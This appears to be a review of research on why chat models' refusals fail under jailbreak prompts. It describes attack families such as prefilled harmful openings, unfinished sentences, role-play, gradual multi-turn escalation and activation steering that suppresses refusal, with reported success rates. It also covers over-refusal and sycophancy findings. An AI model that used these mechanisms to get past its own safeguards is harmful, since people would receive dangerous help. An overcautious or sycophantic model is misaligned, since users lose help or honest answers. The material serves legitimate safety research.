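# Refusal and Coherence in Chat Models under Jailbreak Prompts

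## Chat models, refusals and jailbreak conversations

A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer users in a dialogue. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on chat models. Developers train these models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon or a fraud, and a reply that does so is called a refusal. Developers also want replies to be readable, on topic and consistent with the earlier conversation. These two aims rarely conflict in ordinary use, but they do under jailbreak prompts, which are messages or whole conversations written to get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Many of these prompts work by setting up a conversation in which a refusal would seem out of place.

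### How a text predictor learns to refuse

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, over and over until the reply ends. For a conversation x and a reply made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

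P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on everything to its left, so the opening words of a reply bear on all the rest.

The model learns these probabilities in pretraining, when the developer adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable across an enormous body of text. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) that was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. After pretraining alone, a model continues text well but has no consistent habit of answering users. Given a question, it may answer or write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

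Instruction tuning teaches a model to reply in dialogue. It is a form of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Here the examples are dialogues with good replies, and the model is still trained to predict the next token. Preference training then uses replies that the model itself has written. People or another model judge which replies are better, and the training makes replies like the better ones more probable. Developers often do this with reinforcement learning, in which each reply receives a numerical reward.

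Refusals enter at both stages. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the traditional practice at OpenAI as a yes-or-no decision about the user's prompt: if the prompt looked safe, the model learned to comply in full, and if it looked unsafe, to refuse outright. Their replacement, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, rewards the reply instead. One score, s, runs from 0 for a severe breach of the safety policy to 1 for full compliance with it; another, h, runs from 0 to 1 for helpfulness; and the reward is

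r = h · s

A dangerous answer scores zero however useful it is, because s is zero, while a curt refusal is fully safe but scores low because h is low. When the policy rules out a full answer, a reply can still score well by staying within the policy and helping the user in some other way, since constructive alternatives and a well-explained refusal count toward h.

Reflection AI describes in more detail how it made the fine-tuning examples for Beam. Its engineers showed a model the company's safety policy together with a request and collected several candidate answers, each with its reasoning. A judge model threw out candidates that complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Another model rewrote the remaining reasoning so that it read as general deliberation about safety. The engineers then removed the policy from the examples and trained Beam on them, so that it had to produce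 the reasoning without seeing the policy. They worked in rounds, attacking each version of the model and adding the successful attacks to the next round's data. Safety examples made up only 1.6% of the fine-tuning set for this stage.

The same data included harmless requests that look harmful, to counter over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, which is a constant risk in this kind of training. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for answering harmless tasks and for refusing or redirecting harmful ones. Even so, across training iterations, Reflection AI kept finding that improvement on one came at the expense of the other. For the released model, reinforcement learning raised refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and cut compliance with harmless requests by 10.5%. A later stage merged this safety-trained model with one trained for capability, which lowered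 refusal of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. (The reinforcement-learning mix had five harmful tasks for every harmless one, which may account for some of the swing.) These figures come from one company's own test, but they track the model through training, and they show that stages that changed its refusal of harmful requests also changed its compliance with harmless ones.

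Developers know that making a model refuse more often has downsides. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should never treat an unhelpful response as "an automatically safe choice". They point out that refusing can never breach the document's absolute prohibitions, but that overcautious refusal still has serious drawbacks.

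### What the model reads before each reply

A chat model has no running memory of a conversation in the way a person does. Each time it answers, it takes in the conversation so far as one long text, its own earlier replies included, and predicts what comes next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, makes the arrangement visible: the programmer sends the full history with every request. (A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic store the history between requests. That changes who keeps the record, and the model's answer still depends on all of it.)

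According to the guide, programmers may also write Claude's earlier replies themselves. The history can therefore contain a concession the model never made, and the model cannot reliably detect this from the text alone. Reflection AI trained Beam for this case on conversations in which an earlier turn already contained forbidden content, fine-tuning only on the last turn, where the right reply was to recover and refuse.

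A model's real concessions also stay in the conversation history. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) suggest that once a model has begun to go along with a harmful aim, its own replies may make further compliance more likely, though their experiments do not isolate that cause.

### Direct requests and jailbreaks

A direct request is a harmful request stated plainly, and it serves as the baseline for comparison. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) define a jailbreak as a prompt that keeps the same harmful intent but adds framing that moves the model away from the refusal it would have given to the plain version. They call this a failure of invariance. The definition is useful because researchers can test for the fault by making the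 same request plainly and in disguise, then comparing the responses.

A single-turn attack puts everything into one message, while a multi-turn attack spreads over several, and the intent may not show in any one of them. Conversation length varies widely between studies. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,364 conversations from 48 students attacking a small Italian-English model, with about three adversarial messages in each. The dialogues written for *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) run from three to ten turns. Salmani and Lewis continued theirs until the tested model had replied 51 times.

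Researchers sort jailbreaks in different ways, but five broad families cover most of what they test. Role-play and fiction present the request as part of a character's role or a story. Persuasion uses tactics people use on each other, such as argument, claimed authority, flattery or urgency. Disguised wording changes a request's spelling, encoding or format but keeps its meaning. Gradual escalation starts with harmless conversation and moves toward the harmful request in small steps. Automated search uses a program to generate many prompts and refine them based on the target model's responses.

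Giarrusso and colleagues distinguish seven families, including the first three above under slightly different names. The others include false claims of special privileges and prompts that overload the model with competing tasks. *JailMeter* (2026), a framework for evaluating attacks, has separate classes for multi-turn and optimisation-based jailbreaks. The families can overlap, and attackers often combine them.

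Jailbreak methods also differ in how much they depend on the model's coherence. Role-play depends on it heavily, and Cao and colleagues describe role-play as exploiting the model's consistency within the role it has taken on. Gradual escalation requires the model to keep following the thread of the conversation. Disguised wording works more by making a request look unlike anything in the refusal training, so it could succeed even if the model gave no special weight to the conversation so far.

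### Three senses of coherence

Coherence covers fluency, relevance and consistency, and a reply can have any one of these without the others. A reply is fluent if a reader can follow the text, relevant if it addresses the request, and consistent if it agrees with what the conversation has already established, including the model's own statements.

If a user says she is vegetarian and a few turns later asks for a quick supper, a clear recipe for chicken with rice is fluent and relevant but inconsistent with what she said earlier. A polished paragraph on the history of the fork is fluent and consistent but irrelevant to her request. A jumble of words about lentils, onions and a pan might be relevant and consistent but unreadable.

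The literature uses the word "coherence" more loosely than this. *OpeNLGauge* (2025), a method for grading machine-written text, uses it only for how well a reply continues the previous dialogue, and notes that this overlaps with relevance. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026), a test of spoken dialogue systems, separates the two more strictly. Its judge model scores relevance and consistency from 0 to 2 in separate passes, and is told in each pass to ignore both the other quality and factual accuracy.

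When Cao and colleagues score "consistency", they measure whether a model holds to a safe position under pressure, not whether it agrees with earlier text. The two can conflict. If a model gives in on the third turn, refusing on the fourth restores the safe position but contradicts the model's previous reply. A reader who wants safe models will gladly accept that contradiction, but a model trained to keep its replies in line with the conversation has some tendency to avoid it.

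### Five kinds of reply

Many replies fall between a refusal and a harmful answer. For example, a user might spend several turns working with a chat model on a sign for her new bakery, then ask it for a five-star review of the shop signed by a made-up customer. The request is only mildly dishonest, and the model can give five kinds of reply.

| Kind of reply | In the bakery conversation |
|---|---|
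| Flat refusal | The model says it will not write a fake review, and stops. |
| Safe completion | The model declines to invent a customer and writes a card for the counter that invites real customers to post a review. |
| Partial compliance | The model writes a few warm sentences in a customer's voice, without the name or the details that would make them convincing. |
| Full compliance | The model writes the whole review, with a name and an invented visit. |
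| Incoherent or off-topic text | The model produces a tidy paragraph on the history of rye bread, or a string of broken phrases. |

Safe completion is difficult to distinguish from partial compliance. A safe completion gives whatever help is harmless and withholds the rest, while partial compliance includes some of what should have been withheld. Researchers do not always use the labels this way. *FalseReject* (2025), a dataset for reducing over-refusal, has a class named "safe partial compliance" that amounts to safe completion. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), which studies how users react to refusals, uses "partial compliance" for a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague and doesn't disclose that anything was withheld. Such a reply could meet either definition above, depending on what the vague part reveals.

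Some replies both refuse and comply. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) counts replies that first decline and then answer as partial refusals. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) treats partial refusal as a sign that following the user and following the safety rules are competing objectives. These replies can be fluent and relevant throughout while contradicting themselves. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, sensibly classifies them by content rather than tone. It counts a safety disclaimer followed by real instructions as compliance, and hedged general principles as compliance only if they are concrete enough to advance the harmful request.

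Incoherent and off-topic replies are usually classified with too little care. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) separates fluent text on the wrong subject from fragments. It also has a label for replies that look like the harmful content the user wanted but fake or omit the substance. These replies give the user nothing harmful, but they aren't refusals either, and incoherence doesn't show that a model has become more careful. A judge (the rule, classifier or model that labels a reply) with only the labels "safe" and "unsafe" may well label them safe, whereas Reflection AI marks an incoherent reply as a failure on both harmful and harmless requests.

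### Two rates and two questions

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a reply that the judge counts as a success. The safe-response rate is the share of replies that the judge labels safe.

When each request gets one reply and both rates use the same judgement, the safe-response rate and the ASR add up to 100%. Han and colleagues report the complement of ASR as a "defense win rate". With more than one reply per request, the two rates may not add up to 100%. For example, if a model gives ten replies to each of a hundred harmful requests, and one of the ten is unsafe each time, the safe-response rate is 90%. The ASR for the same replies is 100% if one unsafe reply is enough for an attack to succeed.

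Two questions remain about any chat model that refuses. How much does refusing reduce coherence, in each of its three senses? And what information is lost when someone averages the labels on thousands of replies into one safety score?

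## Why the pull to continue a text competes with refusal

Pretraining teaches a model to write whatever fits the text so far. Safety training later teaches it to stop when that text would be harmful. Since 2023, researchers have worked on the hypothesis that both tendencies persist and compete in the finished chat model, and that many jailbreak prompts succeed by strengthening the pull to continue. If that is right, a model that refuses a well-made jailbreak prompt has to write something that fits the conversation less well than compliance would.

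### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes a refusal both an unlikely continuation and a failure to follow instructions. The second, which doesn't involve competing objectives, is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form it has never learned to refuse.

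Wei and colleagues tried 30 attacks on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the leading models of the time, and labelled the replies by hand. Their main set held 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. The best evidence for competing objectives came from matched pairs of attacks. One attack set the opening words of the reply and got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 22% of the requests, while a version with a neutral opening did so on 6%. Another attack restricted how the model could phrase its reply and succeeded on 25% of the requests, but on none when the researchers reversed the restrictions. These counts are small (22% of 32 is seven requests), and the attack on opening words never worked on Claude v1.3.

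For mismatched generalisation, they compared models of different ability on requests in disguised wording. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read one of the disguises. Only 3% of its replies were harmful, and 91% were too confused or off-topic to label either way. GPT-4, the more capable model, was less safe here because it understood the requests, and it gave harmful answers to 34% of them.

Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not resolve the competition between objectives. The training recipe behind GPT-4 penalised a model for diverging from its pretrained version and kept rewarding it for predicting pretraining text, so the trade-off was part of the training objective. However, they could not inspect the models' internals, and they described their evidence for both explanations as indirect.

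Later in 2023, Yin, Ding and Liu described the same conflict in Freudian terms in *Alignment Is Not Sufficient to Prevent Large Language Models from Generating Harmful Information*. They compared a model's "desire for continuity" to the id and its safety training to the super-ego. Their evidence is weak because it consists mainly of single examples from older GPT-3 models, and "desire" is a metaphor for a set of probabilities.

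The attacks by Yin and colleagues did not work on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight chat model from Meta, so the researchers looked at which tokens were most probable at the start of its reply. The most probable was a line break, followed by the word "I". Both let a text turn towards refusal without changing direction abruptly, since a line break closes one thought and "I" moves the focus to the speaker. When the researchers made both tokens less probable, the model produced a harmful answer. They concluded that safety training had taught the model to refuse in ways that kept the text continuous. Another possible explanation is that the refusals in the model's training data happened to begin that way.

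### Why the first words matter so much

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in a reply safety training has its effect. They compared chat models with their base models (the same models after pretraining alone) using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two distributions P and Q over the next token t, it is

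D(P ‖ Q) = Σₜ P(t) · log [P(t) / Q(t)]

and it equals zero when the two are identical. Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful requests, attached a harmful answer to each, and computed the divergence at every token of the answer. For both model families they tested, Llama 2 and Gemma, it was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model's predictions looked much like those of a model with no safety training.

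They call this shallow alignment. It follows from the way the probability of a reply breaks into factors. For a harmful answer h with tokens h₁ to hₙ,

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(h₂ … hₙ | x, h₁)

If training pushes the first factor close to zero, the product is also close to zero, even if the second factor stays as high as it was. Ordinary training does little to lower the second factor. People who write example replies do not write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a half-written harmful answer to penalise.

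The shortcut works well as long as the reply begins with a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to the harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues then had the base model, which had no safety training, complete replies that began with a refusal phrase. Its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had learned from its training text what usually follows an apology.

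The same dependence weakens the chat model's refusals. Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful text for 42.1% of requests when its response began with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and for 57.0% when it began with the first forty.

To deepen the training, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 256 examples in which a reply starts as a harmful answer and switches abruptly to a refusal. They mixed these with ordinary requests and the model's own earlier answers to them. They describe the switching examples as "not even coherent in natural language", so neither people nor models would write them unprompted. After the fine-tuning, the two rates above fell to 2.8% and 4.5%. The success rate of an automated-search attack on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. The model's win rate against an older reference model on ordinary requests fell from 51.8%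 to 49.5%.

This result fits the hypothesis less neatly than it first appears to. The model had to learn to write inconsistent text, as the hypothesis would predict, but it learned this from a few hundred examples and its ordinary replies barely suffered. Some of what looks like a deep pull to continue may therefore be a gap in the training data, which is closer to mismatched generalisation than to competing objectives. (Reflection AI's training of Beam on conversations that already contained forbidden content addresses much the same gap.)

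*ShallowDefend* (2026) treats shallow alignment as still normal in current models, not only in those of 2023 and 2024, and tries to make use of it. Its method keeps the safety decision early in the output but replaces the stock refusal phrase with an assessment of the request and an explicit decision. The trained model then diverges from the model without this training throughout the assessment, with the divergence peaking near the decision and fading afterwards.

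### Refusing in the middle of a sentence

A refusal reads oddly once a harmful sentence has begun. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) tested six open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families with 210 harmful questions. Every model gave harmful text more often when the prompt left a sentence unfinished than when it asked a complete question, though the newer models gave it less often in both cases. When the models refused, they mostly did so after finishing the sentence. Kim and colleagues counted any trace of harmful content as a successful attack, so their attack success rate (ASR) includes replies that soon turned into refusals.

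Kim and colleagues sorted the unfinished prompts into nine kinds. Two of these, including one that signalled a correction, made the models safer than the complete question did. They suggest that a correction encourages the model to reconsider the preceding text, so a refusal can follow naturally. This supports the hypothesis in a way that a list of successful attacks could not, because it suggests that the effect depends on whether a refusal would fit, and not merely on whether the sentence is incomplete.

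Training models to refuse mid-sentence worked less well for Kim and colleagues than it had for Qi and colleagues. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on some kinds of unfinished prompt. It improved clearly on one kind it had seen in training, but became more vulnerable to most of the kinds it hadn't seen. It also improved more on complete questions than on the incomplete ones the training targeted. The same training made Qwen3-4B refuse earlier, but raised its attack success rate and degraded its text. Qi and colleagues had cut off their harmful answers at random points, up to 100 tokens in, and this variety may explain part of the difference. The models and attacks also differed, so the comparison doesn't establish this.

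The pull to continue can also keep a refusal going. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of informal research notes, traces how the company's Haiku model handled a lightly disguised question about how to detect a bomb. The model refused this harmless question and wrongly implied that the user had asked how to create a bomb. According to the analysis, the opening words of the refusal created pressure to name something that the model would refuse to do. When the researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to refusing, the model correctly named bomb detection. An earlier analysis had found the same pressure carrying a harmful sentence to its end. Together, the findings suggest that coherence favours whichever kind of reply has already started, though the researchers ask readers to treat the bomb-detection result as preliminary, and it concerns a single family of prompts.

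### Safety heads and continuation heads

These studies infer a competition from what models write. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks for it inside two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It examines their attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to the position where the model is predicting the next one. A model of this size has several hundred to about a thousand attention heads, spread over its layers.

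Their first step was path patching, which swaps a piece of internal activity between two runs of a model to see what it affects. Deng and colleagues used two versions of each harmful request, a clean one that the model usually refused and a jailbreak that it more often answered. They ran the model on both. Then they ran the clean version again, replacing the activity of one head with that head's activity from the jailbreak run. Writing P_clean, P_jail and P_patch for the three resulting distributions over the next token, they scored each head by

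Δ = D(P_clean ‖ P_jail) − D(P_clean ‖ P_patch)

They take a large Δ as a sign that the head lies on the causal path to the jailbreak, but their formula and procedure don't quite match. If a head has no effect, patching it into the clean run changes nothing, so the last term is zero and Δ is as large as it would be for a perfect restoration. Their reading would make sense if they patched from the clean run into the jailbreak run. The ranking of heads therefore deserves some caution, but the later experiments test the chosen heads directly.

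In Llama-2-7B-Chat, most heads had little effect, and the exceptions were mainly in layers 15–17 and 25–27. Deng and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring heads and switched each off in turn under jailbreak prompts. They called a head a safety head if ASR rose and a continuation head if it fell. They then removed or amplified up to three heads of each type together. The table shows ASR for Llama-2-7B-Chat on AdvBench and on two smaller sets of 100 harmful requests each.

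| Intervention on three heads | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 26.0% | 58.0% |
| Safety heads removed | 34.0% | 38.0% | 75.0% |
| Continuation heads removed | 11.2% | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| Safety heads amplified five times | 4.4% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Continuation heads amplified five times | 64.2% | 63.0% | 92.0% |

Removing randomly chosen heads changed ASR by at most two percentage points, so the effects are specific to these heads. The largest effects come from amplification, which pushes a head far beyond its normal activity. Removal is a better guide to what a head ordinarily contributes, and removing the three continuation heads had a modest effect, leaving about two thirds of the original ASR on AdvBench.

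The name "continuation head" is also more specific than the definition justifies. Deng and colleagues label heads by their effect on ASR, so a head that made the model more compliant for a reason unrelated to continuation would get the same label.

### Steering with the two kinds of head

Deng and colleagues turned their finding into a steering method, which means one that changes a model's internal activations while it writes. (Other steering methods belong with the wider range of defences.) At each token, the model runs three times: once unchanged, once with its safety heads amplified, and once with its continuation heads amplified. Each run gives a list of logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The method combines them as

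z = z_base + α · (z_safety − z_cont)

and picks the token with the highest score. A token gains if the safety heads favour it and loses if the continuation heads do. The number α sets the strength, 3 for Llama and 2 for Qwen.

Running the model three times per token takes a lot of compute, so Deng and colleagues also made a distilled version that needs only one run. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model to reproduce the steered model's token probabilities on AdvBench requests. They compared both versions with ordinary safety fine-tuning and with steering by randomly chosen heads. IFEval, in the last column, measures how often a model follows instructions correctly.

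| Model and method | ASR, JailbreakBench | ASR, MaliciousInstruct | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, unchanged | 26.0% | 58.0% | 31.6% |
| Safety fine-tuning | 8.0% | 10.0% | 26.3% |
| Steering, random heads | 24.0% | 53.0% | 28.8% |
| Steering, chosen heads | 11.0% | 10.0% | 29.8% |
| Distilled version | 9.0% | 12.0% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, unchanged | 36.0% | 68.0% | 72.5% |
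| Safety fine-tuning | 18.0% | 11.0% | 59.2% |
| Steering, random heads | 30.0% | 67.0% | 65.1% |
| Steering, chosen heads | 9.0% | 7.0% | 61.6% |
| Distilled version | 8.0% | 5.0% | 71.9% |

Safety fine-tuning sharply reduced the attack success rate in both models but lowered Qwen's instruction-following score by 13.3 points. Steering lowered that score by 10.9 points. The distilled version kept the attack success rate low and lowered the score by only 0.6 points, and it matched the unchanged model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

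Steering Qwen with the random heads hardly improved its safety but still lowered its IFEval score by 7.4 points, so much of the damage from steering probably comes from disturbing the model at every token rather than from refusal itself. Deng and colleagues similarly suggest that the distilled version does better because repeated intervention may make the writing unstable.

These results look stronger than the evaluation justifies, for two reasons. The researchers chose α by comparing ASR on the same two test sets for which they report results. And neither IFEval nor MMLU measures over-refusal, so a model that had started refusing harmless requests that contain an alarming word could still score well on both.

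### Recognising harm without refusing

*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that recognizing harm and refusing are separate mechanisms, so a model can answer a request it has registered as harmful. The study examined a model's internal activity at the end of the user's instruction and at the end of the formatting markers that follow it. When the model went on to answer a harmful request, its activity at the end of the instruction resembled its activity for harmful requests it refused, but after the markers it resembled its activity for harmless requests it answered. The model seemed to register the harm first and settle on a response a few tokens later.

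Zhao and colleagues extracted from these patterns two directions in the space of possible activations, one along which harmfulness varies and one along which refusal varies. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

A further test separated the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions. The researchers asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer for harmful requests and "No" for harmless ones, so that judging a request harmful and refusing it called for opposite words. When asked about baking a cake, the model answered "No". It switched to "Certainly" when they pushed its activity along the harmfulness direction, but still answered "No" when they pushed along the refusal direction. Pushing along the refusal direction only made the model more likely to sound as if it were declining,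 without changing its judgment of harm.

The separation also explains over-refusal, since a model may refuse a request that it has internally classed as harmless. Zhao and colleagues report the reverse for jailbreaks, where models still identified the prompts as harmful but answered them anyway. This is consistent with a competition in which something else overrides refusal after the model has recognised the harm.

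Deng and colleagues ran a similar test on their safety heads. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, removing the heads cut the share of harmful requests that the model recognised from 89.0% to 51.5%. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing them didn't change recognition, but amplifying them fivefold lowered it from 97.1% to 44.6%, apparently because the model answered "No" to many harmful requests as a form of refusal. So the heads mainly help Llama recognise harm, but mainly help Qwen refuse. In Llama, at least, part of what looked like competition between continuing and refusing may depend on whether the model recognises the harm.

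*HARC* (2026) confirms that harmfulness and refusal have separable directions, but finds that jailbreaks suppress these directions before the model has written anything. If refusal is already weak at that point, any pull to continue must come from the prompt rather than from the model's own words.

### Refusal and the model's persona

A chat model also writes in character, usually as a helpful assistant, and staying in character is one form of consistency. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) tested whether refusal depends on that character. They extracted a direction for a compliant persona by comparing a model's activity under instructions to be compliant and under opposite instructions. When they added this direction at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model's refusal rate on 313 harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%.

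The persona direction was only weakly opposed to the refusal direction, with a cosine of −0.18 (exact opposites would have a cosine of −1). Strengthening the refusal direction at layer 14, before the persona took effect, left the refusal rate at 2.6%, but strengthening it at layers 22 and 24 brought the rate back to 65.5%. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal, but the persona prevents the model from expressing it.

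The main evidence for this is an experiment that added the persona direction at layer 20 and then removed it. Removing it at the same layer restored refusal to 96.8%, but this largely just undoes the addition. Removing it at layer 22 is more informative. That restored refusal to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left it at 1.6%, so the persona direction was still suppressing refusal two layers later. The pattern in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was similar but weaker. Steering lowered refusal from 69.0% to 31.9%, and removal at layer 22 raised it to 75.7%.

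A model can stop refusing without giving useful harmful answers. Of the steered Llama model's replies, 42.2% got past its safety training and 56.2% were degenerate, Zhong and Li's term for incoherent text and partial leaks. Suppressing refusal this way also made the model much less fluent. The experiment changes activations directly, so it does not show that role-play prompts work the same way, although it makes that more plausible.

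### Failures that need no competition

Deng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for a competition inside the model, but they tested only one prompt structure on two models, each with about seven billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024. They name role-play, multi-turn attacks and automated search as cases still to test. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) extends the head-level evidence to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It identifies a small set of heads that suppress refusal, and removing them makes refusals more frequent. Both this paper and Deng's work on continuation heads show that certain heads work against refusal, but neither shows that those heads promote coherence.

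In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted a direction from one class of jailbreaks and found that it could also make quite different classes less effective. This gives some reason to expect that different jailbreaks share a mechanism. That mechanism could be a pull to continue the text, but it could also be the weakened sense of harm that *HARC* describes.

Other failures can be explained without this competition. When GPT-4 answered disguised requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't read, the most likely explanation is that GPT-4's safety training had never covered text of that kind. A model with no special tendency to continue a text would fail in the same way. The two problems also need different remedies. Wider training data should help with unfamiliar disguises, but a real conflict between objectives would persist however many examples a developer added.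 The work on mid-sentence refusal shows signs of both problems. Qi and colleagues needed only a few hundred examples, but Kim and colleagues found that similar training barely carried over to new cases.

Another limitation is that Deng and colleagues cut every reply off at 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words, reasoning that refusal and continuation usually show early. Kim and colleagues found that refusals often come only after the first sentence, so some replies that counted as successful attacks might have turned into refusals a few words later. Such short replies also can't show what happens over many turns, when a model's earlier concessions become part of the text it has to continue.

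## How refusals hold up over a long conversation

A chat model that refuses a request at first may comply later in the conversation. The user can ask again, reword the request or ask for a smaller part of it, and each time the model predicts a new reply from the longer conversation. In several recent tests, models that mostly refused at first complied within a few turns in a large share of conversations. Researchers know much less about why. One explanation is that models stay consistent with their earlier concessions, but they also comply when they haven't made any.

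### How a concession changes the next reply

A chat model's input includes its own earlier replies, so anything it has conceded affects what it writes next. In the bakery conversation, suppose the model has partly complied by writing a few warm sentences in a customer's voice. When the user asks for a name to go with them, the model is continuing a conversation in which the assistant writes customer reviews for this shop, so a name follows easily. A refusal would have to contradict the previous reply or explain why something acceptable a minute ago no longer is. If the model supplies the name, the next refusal would have to contradict two replies.

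A late refusal can still be coherent, because the model can explain the change of direction by writing that it should not have started the review. But such an admission is a less common continuation than another sentence of the review, so the continuation hypothesis predicts that the model will tend to continue the review.

Conversation history can also make a refusal more likely, because after several refusals another one is the consistent reply. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports that inserting a refusal into a conversation lowered compliance with the same final question.

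Anthropic gives a similar explanation in a post on user well-being, writing that the model "reads this prior dialogue as its own and tries to maintain consistency". To test whether its models could recover from earlier bad responses, the company took real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, some of which older Claude models had handled badly, and had other models continue them from partway through. The older Opus 4.1 gave an appropriate response in only 36% of these tests, while Sonnet 4.5 did so in 73% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 91%. The size of this gap suggests that training can make models much less likely to continue a pattern of bad responses.

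The improvement did not extend to everything. Anthropic ran a similar test on conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. Opus 4.5 changed course only 10% of the time, and Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, 37%. Anthropic attributes the difference to training, since it had taught Haiku to push back more and had reduced that tendency in Opus. (It did not select these conversations for bad replies, so some of them may not have needed correcting.)

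### Fifty-one replies to a persistent user

Salmani and Lewis studied what happens when a user keeps asking, without disguised wording or an assigned persona. They tested the open-weight models GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI, Llama-3.2-3B from Meta and Gemma-4-26B from Google. Each model talked to a copy of itself instructed to play a user with a fixed harmful aim. In one set of conversations, the user wanted specialised medical advice, such as dosing, that ought to come from a professional, and in the other, dangerous information about building a weapon. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

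Salmani and Lewis measure depth by counting both speakers' messages after the opening prompt, so a conversation of depth 11 contains six replies from the tested model and one of depth 101 contains 51. For the short conversations, they generated two alternatives for every message from either speaker and followed every branch, which gives 2¹¹ = 2,048 branches at depth 11. They built ten such trees for each model and prompt. Because the number of branches doubles with each message, this method is impractical much beyond depth 11. For the long conversations, they instead sampled 2,500 single paths for each model and prompt.

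| Model and request | Safe at first reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Safe-response rates fell from 85–100% at the first reply to 38–61% at the sixth and 15–44% at the last. Most of the loss came over the first six replies, when the rates fell by 39 to 57 percentage points, compared with 16 to 23 over the next 45. A benchmark would need multi-turn conversations to detect this decline, though ten turns would be enough to show much of it.

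The rates also understate how many conversations contained an unsafe reply. If a model gives in at the tenth reply and refuses again at the fifty-first, that conversation counts as safe in the last column. Only 15% of Gemma's final replies to the medical user were safe, so at least 85% of those conversations contained an unsafe reply.

Salmani and Lewis also ran the classifier on the simulated user's messages. Many of the early messages were unsafe, but the share of safe ones generally rose as the conversations went on, and it was near or above half much of the time after depths 30 to 40. Meanwhile, the tested model's replies kept getting less safe. If each reply depended only on the message just before it, the replies should have become safer too. Their decline suggests that something had built up earlier in the conversation, such as the user's previous requests or the model's own concessions.

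It isn't proof, because a message can look harmless alone and still ask for something harmful. "And what comes after that?" contains nothing for a classifier to flag, because its meaning depends entirely on the preceding turns. The messages may have become milder because the attack was working, since a user who is getting answers doesn't need to restate the aim. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that indirect wording could explain part of the pattern.

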